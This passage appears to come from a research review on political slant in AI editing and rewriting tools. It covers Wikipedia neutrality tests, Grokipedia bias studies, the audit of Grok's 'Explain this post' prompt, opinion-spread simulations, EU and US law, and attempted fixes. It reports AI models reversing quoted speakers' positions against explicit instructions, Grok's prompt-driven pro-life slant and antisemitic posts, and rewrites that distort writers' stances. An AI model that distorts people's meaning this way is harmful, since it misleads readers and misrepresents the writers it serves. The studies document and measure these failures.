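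### Applying Wikipedia's neutrality rule

The best-known definition of neutral writing is Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. Under this policy, editors should not state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, or facts as opinions. They should also avoid judgmental language and indicate how prominent the opposing views are.

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could apply this policy, using sentences that Wikipedia editors had corrected for bias between 2004 and 2019. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium, which were current in early 2024, so the results are best treated as evidence about models of that time.

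The first task was to say whether a sentence was biased. Half of the sentences were originals and half were the editors' corrected versions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best combination of model and prompt was right 64% of the time. Giving the models Wikipedia's policy made no significant difference. Without examples, GPT-3.5 labeled 83% of the sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium labeled too many neutral.

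In many of the errors, the models reacted to a single word. For example, they flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 explained that "hypocrite" was an opinion stated as fact, but the sentence only reported what the advertisement said.

In the second task, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased sentences under four sets of instructions. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the set of words the model removed, *A*, with the set the Wikipedia editor removed, *B*:

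precision = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|  recall = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|

Recall is the share of the editor's deletions that the model also made. Precision is the share of the model's deletions that the editor also made. If an editor deleted only "unfortunately" and the model deleted that and four other words, recall would be 100% and precision 20%.

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
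| Criticise the sentence, then rewrite it | 29% | 89% |
| The same, changing only what is necessary | 36% | 82% |
| Rewrite it directly | 37% | 77% |
| The same, changing only what is necessary | 47% | 67% |

On average, the model made 79% of the editors' deletions, but only 37% of its own deletions matched theirs. Telling it to edit sparingly improved precision but lowered recall. The model also added about eight words per sentence and removed about six, whereas editors added 1.4 and removed 2.4.

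Some of the additions made the text less neutral. An editor deleted "noted" from a caption that called Mathew Brady a "noted photographer", but one of GPT-4's versions replaced the word with longer praise, "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". In another case, GPT-4 did better than the editor. The original said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat".

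The researchers then showed 147 Americans pairs of rewrites without saying who had written which. The raters chose the model's version as more neutral in 70% of comparisons and as more fluent in 61%. They were ordinary readers, and Wikipedia editors might have chosen differently. GPT-4 had also corrected grammar and smoothed the style, and readers may well mistake fluency for neutrality. If so, a rewrite could seem fairer than the original even if it kept a slant.

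Newer models do better when someone supplies the right part of the policy. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), Sun, Xu and Li used 107 sentences from a noticeboard where Wikipedia editors argue about neutrality. They broke the policy into more than a hundred short rules, each with a condition and an action. A model checked which conditions a sentence met and rewrote it using only the matching actions. For a sentence that called Hamas a "militant organization", a search for related text returned advice on describing political movements, but the rule that applied was to attribute a disputed label to whoever uses it.

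DeepSeek-V4 fixed 32.7% of the sentences without the policy, 63.5% with all its rules and 68.2% with only the applicable rules. The last gain was about five sentences, so most of the benefit came from having the rules at all. The models also preserved less of the original content when they fixed more sentences. DeepSeek's preservation score fell from 4.70 to 4.13 out of 5, and a smaller Qwen model's fell from 4.94 to 3.70. Another language model did the scoring, but two people who checked 40 cases ranked the methods in the same order.

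English Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles (IBTimes UK, *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, 2026). Co-founder Jimmy Wales had said in June that Wikipedia doesn't trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly (Kitson, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026). His stated concern was that AI invents facts, not that it slants text.

### An encyclopedia that promises less bias

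Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI wrote with its Grok model, is the largest attempt so far to have a model produce a more neutral reference work. It covers many of the same topics as Wikipedia. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) finds that Grokipedia mostly keeps Wikipedia's narrative structure but frames events in more moralised and conflict-oriented language.

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026), Koch and Posztos compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. A classifier estimated, sentence by sentence, whether the author supported conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia by an average of 0.126, while the average for Democrats barely differed (0.001). For politicians with a voting record in Congress, the difference in November was roughly

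0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

where ideology runs from about −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative).

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia moves biographies towards both ends of the political spectrum, compared with Wikipedia, and doesn't favour a party. Their formula supports the movement towards both ends, but it also includes a general shift to the right, so a biography moves left only if the politician scores below about −0.3. If Wikipedia leans left, part of that shift could be a correction. The classifier also can't distinguish sharing a politician's views from describing them at length.

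In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked four language models to judge articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia. They judged that Wikipedia favoured socially liberal politicians and that Grokipedia especially favoured those on the economic right.

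The judges disagreed widely about how much bias there was. Given the same definition and the same articles, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 86.9% neutral. A developer could therefore get a favorable neutrality rating by choosing a lenient judge. The comparison between the two encyclopedias is more trustworthy because a judge's general strictness affects the ratings of both.

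### Quotations that changed sides

A neutral account of a dispute usually has to report what people on each side said. Yoo and Shin (2025) tested this in *Fair or Framed?* by having seven language models write 10,850 news articles on 31 political topics. For each article, a model received ten opinions from invented people. Between one and nine of the opinions were left-wing, and the rest were right-wing. The model was told to quote the opinions without distorting them.

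Depending on the model, between 33% and 38% of the quotations reversed the speaker's position. An opponent of gun control could, for instance, appear as a supporter. With a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, 67% of the reversals turned a right-wing speaker into a left-wing one, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. Reversing a speaker's position is worse than polishing a text badly in one respect, because the person quoted doesn't get to approve the wording.

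The models also treated minority opinions unevenly. Yoo and Shin measured this as

*P*(left-leaning article | left in the minority) − *P*(right-leaning article | right in the minority)

A model that treated both sides equally would score 0. DeepSeek scored 0.254, meaning a left-wing minority was about 25 percentage points more likely than a right-wing one to get an article that leaned toward its side. GPT-3.5 scored 0.161 and Mistral Small 0.071, while GPT-4o's score of −0.008 was indistinguishable from zero.

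Even when opinions were evenly split, only 11% of the articles were neutral on average. This is weak evidence about neutral rewriting, because the prompt told the models they were journalists with no obligation to be neutral. That instruction doesn't excuse the reversed quotations, which the same prompt prohibited.

The rate of reversals is so high that the labels need a closer check. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and two people agreed with them almost perfectly on 150 articles, but all 150 were about immigration and came from one model. Reversals were also more common when the original opinion was explicit, which is odd because a plain statement should be harder to misread. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may quote more carefully.

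### Making liberal headlines acceptable to conservatives

Neutral wording might also help people consider views they would normally dismiss. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini to edit only the headlines and one-sentence teasers of ten opinion pieces from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. They chose the pieces that conservatives had trusted least in an earlier test.

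In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotional words with milder ones. "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate". The second experiment allowed deeper reframing, and the model changed the headline to say that Trump's action was "viewed as permitting discrimination" and wrote in the teaser that the action was meant to "simplify hiring regulations".

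Feroz and Kunst also had o3-mini respond as each reader, to test whether it could predict the effect of its own edits. The table shows how the edits changed conservatives' ratings, in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Word changes: real readers | Word changes: simulated | Reframing: real readers | Reframing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
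| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Open to considering the view | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |

The word changes had no effect distinguishable from zero on the 176 real readers. Reframing modestly affected all four ratings among another 176 conservatives. It didn't put off the 172 liberals in the second experiment, who trusted the reframed headlines slightly more than the originals.

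The model overestimated the effect of its edits, most seriously for the word changes, which had no effect. Five other OpenAI models also predicted that the word changes would work, and GPT-5's predictions were no more realistic than those of the older models. Three of the six models predicted a backlash from liberals that did not occur. All six also predicted that reframing would work best on people with a strong political identity, but it worked best on people who distrusted the media. A newsroom that tested its edits only on simulated readers would have adopted the ineffective word changes.

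Feroz and Kunst conclude that the depth of the edit was decisive. That is plausible, but the second prompt also asked for "a conservative communication style", so readers may have trusted the headlines more because they sounded more conservative. "Simplify hiring regulations", for example, is how a supporter of the order would put it. The researchers didn't test the reverse, with Fox News headlines rewritten for liberals.

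The edits changed content as well as tone. Other conservatives who compared the versions side by side reported a change in the factual claims in 24% of judgments for the word changes and 38.1% for the reframing. Even the light edit replaced "attack" with "criticism", which understates what an executive order does. The reframed headline attributes the columnist's main claim to unnamed people. Conservatives may have trusted the reframed version more partly because it asserted less.

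### Whether a disputed word has a neutral replacement

Many neutral edits are uncontroversial, such as deleting "unfortunately" from a sentence about a declining language. Neutral editing is harder when every available word is associated with one side.

Koch and Posztos's main example compares two descriptions of Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio. In Wikipedia, he signed a bill "prohibiting abortions after a fetal heartbeat is detected". In Grokipedia, he is a "longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives rises from almost 0 to almost 1. "Pro-life" is the movement's name for itself. But Wikipedia's "fetal heartbeat" is also disputed, because supporters of abortion rights say that an embryo at six weeks has no developed heart. Koch and Posztos describe the same law using "cardiac activity" in "an embryo", which many opponents of abortion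 would find cold.

A plain description sometimes avoids the problem. "People living in the country without legal permission" states the legal fact without calling anyone illegal or suggesting that they only lack paperwork. It is clumsy, but most people on both sides could accept it in a news report. There is no equally plain word for what a pregnant woman is carrying, because "embryo", "fetus" and "unborn child" all suggest something about its moral status.

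Wikipedia attributes contested labels to those who use them, which works well in an encyclopedia. An editor can report which governments call Hamas a terrorist organisation without applying the label. But attributing a claim that is simply true can mislead readers, as in "Some scientists say the planet is warming." Wikipedia's policy prohibits this too, so an editor must first decide whether a claim is seriously contested, and the two sides often disagree about that.

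Attribution makes little sense in a personal post, because readers already know that the writer speaks only for himself or herself. If a tool changes a conservative's "illegal aliens" to "undocumented immigrants", or makes the reverse change for a progressive, it replaces the writer's vocabulary with that of political opponents.

A tool could at least be consistent by replacing both "illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant" or neither. Defenders of inclusive-language editing object that this would ignore a real difference in harm, because many immigrants find "illegal alien" demeaning, while "undocumented immigrant" demeans nobody. That is a good reason to ask a writer to reconsider "illegal alien", but the replacement still isn't neutral, because it removes the illegality, which the writer may think is the whole point. A tool that makes such changes should call them inclusive rather than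 neutral and let the writer decide.

When a model edits someone's own post, the most neutral choice is usually to leave a disputed word alone. An institution writing in its own name has to choose which terms to use for people, but it can publish the list so that anyone who objects can see what it chose.

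## How platform instructions and wide use change the effect

A platform that offers a rewriting tool writes one system prompt for every post the tool rewrites. One sentence in that prompt can change which side the rewrites favour, and a shift too small to notice in one post may matter when it is repeated across millions.

### The audit of "Explain this post"

The best evidence that a platform's own instructions can create a political slant comes from X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses xAI's Grok model to add context to someone else's post. The feature doesn't rewrite the post, but the added context can change how readers interpret it.

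Tsirtsis and colleagues could audit the feature because xAI publishes its prompt. They took tweets about abortion from the collection they had used to study editing, keeping only those still online and at most one per account. This left 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life tweets. Grok explained each tweet five times, with three bullet points each time, producing 1,170 claims (78 × 5 × 3). GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

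When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported its position and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. The researchers measured the difference in support as

*P*(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − *P*(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to back up a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38 points. The gap for contradicting a post was much smaller, at 4 points.

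The prompt contains four guidelines, and the researchers repeated the audit without each one in turn. One guideline tells Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular opinions.) Without this guideline, neither gap was statistically significant. That alone is weak evidence, since a sample of 78 posts can easily miss a small gap. But the researchers also estimated that the guideline increased the support gap by 0.20, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.28. None of the other three guidelines significantly increased both gaps.

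The guideline doesn't mention abortion or conservatives. Grok may have treated the pro-choice position as the mainstream narrative to challenge, although the audit didn't test this explanation. Someone checking the prompt for political bias could easily have missed the guideline, so auditors have to test a prompt's effects as well as read it.

The audit covers one topic, and its posts date from 2016. The labels are also debatable. GPT-5.4's examples of claims supporting abortion included a statistic that childbirth is more dangerous than abortion, so an accurate claim could count as taking a side. The researchers don't report checking the labels against human judgments. Labelling errors could distort the size of the gap, but they wouldn't easily explain why it shrank when one guideline was missing.

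A published prompt may also differ from the one in use. According to Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, a statement from Grok's account in July 2025 attributed Grok's antisemitic posts to several instructions, including one to "follow the tone and context" of the user. Willison also noticed that another line blamed for the posts did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts.

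### Giving an editor a political viewpoint

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested more directly how instructions affect rewriting. They started Gemma 3 12B's system prompt with one of six added sentences, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views", and compared the results with those from the unaltered prompt. The rest of the prompt still included the instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

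More liberal sentences made the edits move tweets further towards liberal positions, including towards Hillary Clinton and away from Donald Trump. Conservative sentences could reverse the model's usual shift in favour of abortion.

An instruction can therefore change the direction of the edits even when another tells the model to preserve meaning. Someone who clicks "improve my post" would normally see neither instruction. The experiment used one small model and very blunt instructions that a platform would be unlikely to adopt. The Grok audit suggests that subtler wording can also matter, though it looked at a different task.

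### How a small shift could spread

Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to study what happens when many people use the same tool. The original model, from 1990, describes how opinions spread, and researchers have tested it in experiments with people. Everyone starts with an opinion and never entirely abandons it. In each round, people read their contacts' posts, move part of the way towards the opinions in them, and post again. In their version, an AI system edits the posts before anyone reads them. People then respond to altered versions of each other's opinions, and the AI edits those responses too.

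In symbols, person *i*'s opinion in the next round is

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = λᵢ *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*))

Here *x*ᵢ(0) is the person's initial opinion, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Stubbornness, λᵢ, is the weight the person gives to that initial opinion. *W*ᵢⱼ is contact *j*'s share of the influence on person *i*, and the shares add up to 1. The function *f* turns the opinion a contact holds into the one that readers see. In its simplest form it is a straight line:

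*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

The neutral point, ν, is the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. The AI pulls every other opinion towards ν, more strongly when *m* is lower. The effect is the same as giving everyone an extra, invisible contact whose opinion is always ν.

Suppose λ = 0.3 for everyone, *m* = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, and the average initial opinion is 0.45, slightly against. Editing everyone's first post changes the average opinion readers see to 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.50, a one-off shift of 0.05.

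Readers give 70% of the weight to what they read, so their own opinions rise by 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 in the first round. Their next posts start from these higher opinions. The AI passes on 80% of the increase and readers again absorb 70% of that, which adds 0.56 × 0.035, or about 0.020. The third round adds about 0.011, and the additions keep shrinking. Their total is

long-run shift = (1 − λ) / [1 − *m*(1 − λ)] × one-off shift = (0.7 / 0.44) × 0.05 ≈ 0.08

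The average settles at about 0.53, so a population that was slightly against the proposal ends up slightly in favour. The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and that each person exerts as much influence in total as they receive, which is true when friends influence each other equally.

The network doesn't always amplify the shift. With the same AI, the result depends on how stubborn people are:

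| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

When stubbornness is above about 0.44, the long-run shift is smaller than the one-off shift, because people's attachment to their initial opinions outweighs the effect of repeated editing.

In the model, a tool that applies the same formula to every post can also affect two communities very differently. If an opponent of the proposal has contacts who average 0.25, the AI moves the opponent by 0.7 × 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.063 towards "in favour" in the first round. It moves a supporter whose contacts average 0.75 by only 0.007, in the other direction. The effect on the opponent is nine times as large because the opponent's contacts are further from the tool's neutral point of 0.70.

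### What the simulations assume

A straight line that moves everyone towards one point can't describe a tool that makes both sides more extreme, so for their simulations Tsirtsis and colleagues replaced it with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's edits on each topic. They ran the simulations on parts of the Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus networks. The Twitter data contained about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links.

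In one simulation, 40% of users initially leaned in favour of abortion and 60% against. The average opinion moved further towards "in favour" as more users adopted the tool. When 60% of users adopted it, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift, depending on how stubborn users were and the mix of initial opinions.

The multiplier of 8.9 is a maximum, and because it is a ratio, it can be large even when the one-off shift is tiny (8.9 times 0.005 is less than 0.05). In the straight-line version, the multiplier is always below (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is the weight people give their own initial opinions. This limit is 2.3 when λ is 0.3, and a multiplier of 8.9 would require λ to be only about a tenth. The fitted curves don't have to obey this limit, but the comparison suggests that 8.9 applies to a very persuadable population.

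The most important assumptions are that adopters run every post through the tool for 100 rounds without ever rejecting or correcting the result, and that readers always take the edited posts at face value. If readers knew how the tool changed opinions and corrected for it, the effect in the model would disappear. Few readers could do this precisely, but some may give less weight to prose that sounds machine-written.

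The simulations also assign initial opinions at random, whereas people tend to follow others who agree with them. They leave out news, elections and the algorithms that decide which posts people see. The curves are based on stance scores that measure a classifier's confidence, so a post that becomes clearer without becoming more persuasive could still shift simulated readers' opinions.

In an extension, the researchers relaxed two of their assumptions by making people less likely to use the AI as their opinions grew stronger, and less stubborn as their contacts disagreed with them more. The average opinion moved further in the AI's direction when strong opinions deterred use more sharply, and less far when disagreement reduced stubbornness more quickly. Both results are surprising, because one would expect less use of the tool to weaken its effect, and less stubborn people moved further in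 the main simulations. The researchers don't explain either result, so the extension provides little reassurance about the original assumptions.

The simulations are therefore better evidence that a shift can spread than of how far it would spread on a real platform, and the researchers call for a large study of actual users. The mechanism is plausible because the nine models in their editing experiment shifted posts in the same direction on most topics. Across millions of users, many of the biases of human copyeditors with different politics would cancel out, but a bias that most models share would not.

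### What European law requires

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that it is legal in the European Union for a tool to shift its users' opinions, and that existing law probably won't prevent the resulting harm. They examine the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines.

| Rule | Main requirement | Why it may not cover a slanted edit |
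|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers mark AI-generated or altered text so that software can detect it | Minor polishing is exempt, and a mark doesn't show what changed |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations disclose AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Personal posts are exempt, as is text for which an editor takes responsibility after human review |
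| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks | Political slant may not count as a systemic risk |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Developers test systems intended to influence votes for bias | A post improver isn't intended to influence votes |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms assess and reduce risks to free expression, public debate and elections | Nobody has shown that slanted edits cause such harm |

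The paper's description of the AI Act as not yet in force is out of date. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026, according to *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, which the European Commission issued in 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment also postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027.

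The marking rule is the most relevant to rewriting. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines exempt grammar correction and minor stylistic polishing that leaves the substance, meaning, style and message unchanged. Rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond such corrections requires a mark. Under this test, a tool that replaced an anti-abortion hashtag with "ProChoice" would have to mark the result. Rewriting African American English in Standard American English arguably also changes the style enough to need a mark, although the guidelines exempt translations and don't mention dialects.

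The same button can produce edits that change a writer's meaning and edits that don't, and the exemption depends on which kind each edit is. To apply it, a provider has to know when its tool has changed the meaning, which is hard to measure automatically. The provider could mark everything, but readers would learn only that AI had altered the text, not that the writer's draft took a different position.

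The Digital Services Act may be more useful against biased edits than Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest. They doubt that such edits qualify as a systemic risk, partly because the edits aren't necessarily false or misleading. But the European Commission describes the systemic-risk duty as covering "actual or foreseeable" harm to public debate from AI-altered content, and gives disinformation as just one example. A regulator could therefore ask a platform to assess its rewriting tool without proof that the tool had changed votes, though it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

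Enforcement is also uncertain, though it does happen. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding under the Digital Services Act that Meta had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Such a case can end in a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. X was fined €120 million under the same law in late 2025, and the EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). The US government has since announced that it will join the effort to overturn the fine (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

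People will dispute whether a slanted edit caused any harm, while the financial losses from scams are obvious. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, raises a similar concern about the investigation into sexualised images, including some of children, that Grok created on X. If regulators can't enforce the law in a case that clear, they are unlikely to do better with more contested content.

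### The US rules on government AI

US federal rules directly address ideological neutrality in AI, but only for AI that the government buys. President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" in July 2025. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gives agencies guidance on applying the order to language models.

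Vendors' models must follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and that developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. New contracts must include both principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on the requirements for its own purchases. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

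Agencies must request basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training or testing, along with a way for users to report biased outputs. They may also request system prompts and political bias test results, but don't have to. The memo sets no minimum score for models. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too weakly.

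These rules would cover a model that an agency bought to polish its letters, but not the tools that LinkedIn and X offer to the public. They also ban encoding partisan judgments only when developers do it "intentionally". The shifts that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured in nine models are probably side effects of training, so they might not breach that ban, though an agency could still argue that the models weren't neutral tools. X's guideline about mainstream narratives would be a difficult case even if the rules covered X, because X chose the wording deliberately but may not have intended the pro-life slant.

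The memo's one example of a bias test is giving a model paired prompts on political topics. This test could miss slanted editing if the prompts only asked for the model's own answers, which don't always predict its edits, as the results on atheism showed. An agency that wants neutral letters would need to give the model paired drafts and compare its edits.

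## What has been tried to make edits fairer

Developers can warn writers about a tool, give the model better instructions, choose among several drafts, or alter the model's internal activity. Most tests of these remedies measured average distortion instead of comparing groups of writers. A remedy that works on average could still help one group more than another.

### Warnings and instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell writers what the tool tends to do and let them correct it. Röttger and colleagues tried this with 669 new writers. Most of them had to dismiss a pop-up before editing the AI's paragraph, and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. The pop-ups described unwelcome effects, such as AI making opinions seem more extreme, welcome ones, such as clearer writing, or both.

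Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version 57.8% of the time. None of the warnings significantly changed either figure. The researchers conclude that ignorance of the risk probably doesn't explain why people accept distorted text. A general warning doesn't show writers which phrase the AI distorted. A tool that highlighted a change from "might" to "will" could have more effect, but the experiment didn't test one.

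Röttger and colleagues also tested an instruction to the model in an experiment with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. They added 113 words to the prompt, explaining that AI help makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asking the model not to distort the writer's stance. AI help made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and 6.2 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The models worked only from bullet points, the kind of input that had led to the most exaggeration, so both figures exceed the 4.5 points in the main study, and the result applies more to ghostwriting than to polishing existing text.

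Tsirtsis and colleagues told all nine models to keep the user's meaning, but the edits still shifted people's positions. Other prompt changes worked better. Asking models to preserve cultural voice reduced the loss of regional expressions, and removing one guideline from X's prompt shrank the pro-life gap in Grok's explanations. Keeping a stance may be harder because the model has to judge how strongly the writer feels.

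Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested several ways to help a model with that judgment. They gave it a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances, and had it write an argument. The same model, with no memory of the task, then read the argument and picked the stance it expressed. The preservation rate is the share of arguments whose stance came back unchanged. For GPT-5.4, averaged over 112 propositions, it was

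(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 ≈ 0.593

The five figures are for "agree strongly", "agree", "neutral", "disagree" and "disagree strongly". Strong opinions nearly always stayed the same, but mild ones usually became strong.

Simple changes to the prompt made little difference. Giving GPT-4o mini worked examples raised its rate from 0.570 to 0.573, and telling it to check its answer against the stance raised it to 0.586. The same kind of check raised GPT-5.4's rate to 0.613, or to 0.637 when the model was told to check as an impartial third party. Also letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer before answering produced a much larger gain, raising the rate to 0.775.

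Despite these gains, the checks alone increased how often GPT-5.4 turned mild agreement into disagreement, from 7.6% of cases to 25.2%. Adding longer reasoning cut this to 1.0%, but it also lowered the preservation of neutral stances from 0.721 to 0.607, so undecided writers would be worse off.

The improvement may also overstate the benefit for a rewriting tool. Liu and colleagues changed the instructions for both writing and reading, so part of the gain could come from the model reading arguments more accurately. Nine people read 100 arguments about whether to abandon AI that GPT-5.4 had written without the changed instructions. The model had reported exaggerated disagreement in its own mild arguments, but the readers didn't find it. They did confirm a worse error, which was that all 20 arguments meant to mildly support abandoning AI opposed it.

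### Choosing among several drafts

Röttger and colleagues had more success when they let the model write freely and then selected the draft closest to the writer's stance. They trained two reward models on their earlier reader ratings. One takes a paragraph and predicts where readers would place the writer's stance on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The other takes a writer's bullet points and predicts where readers would have placed that stance if the writer had written the paragraph unaided.

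For each writer, the AI produced ten drafts. The software then calculated how much more extreme each draft would seem than the writer's own text:

excess = |draft's predicted stance − 50| − |writer's predicted stance − 50|

It multiplied a positive excess by 0.688 and a negative one by 0.448, ignored the sign, and chose the draft with the lowest result. The weights are the shares of writers who had objected to seeming more extreme and more moderate. Suppose the writer's predicted stance is 70, which is 20 points from the middle:

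| Draft | Predicted stance | Excess | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | +20 | 13.8 |
| B | 76 | +6 | 4.1 |
| C | 61 | −9 | 4.0 |

The software would choose draft C, even though draft B is closer to the writer's stance, because the formula penalises exaggeration more than moderation.

The formula can also fail to penalize a draft that reverses the writer's political position. A draft with a predicted stance of 30 is on the opposite side from this writer, but its penalty would be zero because it is also 20 points from the middle. Such reversals may be rare when a capable model works from the writer's own reasons, but they would be a serious risk with the small models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested, which often reversed posts. Comparing the draft's stance score directly with the writer's would fix this.

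Selecting drafts this way cut the increase in perceived extremity by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own only 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without the selection.

The selected drafts also lost some of the qualities writers wanted. AI's boost to perceived confidence fell by 27.3%, its boost to clarity by 26.9%, and its boost to apparent knowledge by 16.7%. Readers infer these qualities from the same words, so a draft that keeps "I think" and "might" makes the writer seem less extreme but also less confident and less clear. The more closely a quality's ratings correlated with those for extremity, the more the selection reduced it (r = 0.72).

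Generating more drafts to choose from might yield one that is clear but still hesitant. However, selection can't help if the model never writes such a draft, and developers have little commercial reason to offer a tool that fewer people prefer.

Writers may also lose some influence if AI edits change readers' impressions of them less. In two further experiments, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more than unaided ones, sending them an extra 1.56 pence of a 20-pence stake in a game where the writer could return some of the money. AI-assisted paragraphs also changed readers' opinions by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale. The advantage was 2.49 pence in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion when AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer a lot, but when it had changed them very little, the trust advantage was small and there was no detectable advantage in persuasion.

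Those comparisons don't prove that distortion makes writing persuasive. AI changed weak writing the most, so the heavily distorted paragraphs probably replaced some of the weakest originals, which were easy to improve on. Writers using a less distorting tool could therefore lose less influence than these figures suggest.

### Steering a model towards a dialect

A developer with access to a model's internal activity can change its preferences without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports a test of this on six open models, using activation steering. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to some of these states while the model runs.

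To find the right numbers, the researchers gave each model 7,000 pairs of texts with the same content, one in African American English (AAE) and one in Standard American English (SAE). At each layer, they subtracted the SAE text's hidden state from the AAE text's, then averaged the differences across pairs. Because both texts in a pair have the same content, averaging should mostly cancel everything except dialect. They scaled the resulting dialect direction, *v*, to a length of 1.

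The next step was to find the layers that mattered most. They scrambled the model's input at the AAE words, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time. If restoring a layer moved the model back towards an AAE ending, that layer was helping it to match the dialect. They chose the four layers with the largest effect and changed each hidden state, *h*, in those layers to

*h*′ = *h* + β*wv*

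where β is the overall strength and *w* gives more weight to the more important layers.

The table shows how often each model chose the AAE ending over the SAE ending after an AAE opening, in the test described earlier. "Examples in the prompt" means showing the model four solved cases, and "fine-tuning" means training a small set of added parameters on matching endings.

| Model | Unchanged | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering |
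|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 48% | 52% | 61% |
| Phi-4 14B | 39% | 45% | 45% | 58% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 30% | 36% | 42% | 50% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 33% | 43% | 43% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 44% | 52% | 51% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 48% | 54% | 65% |

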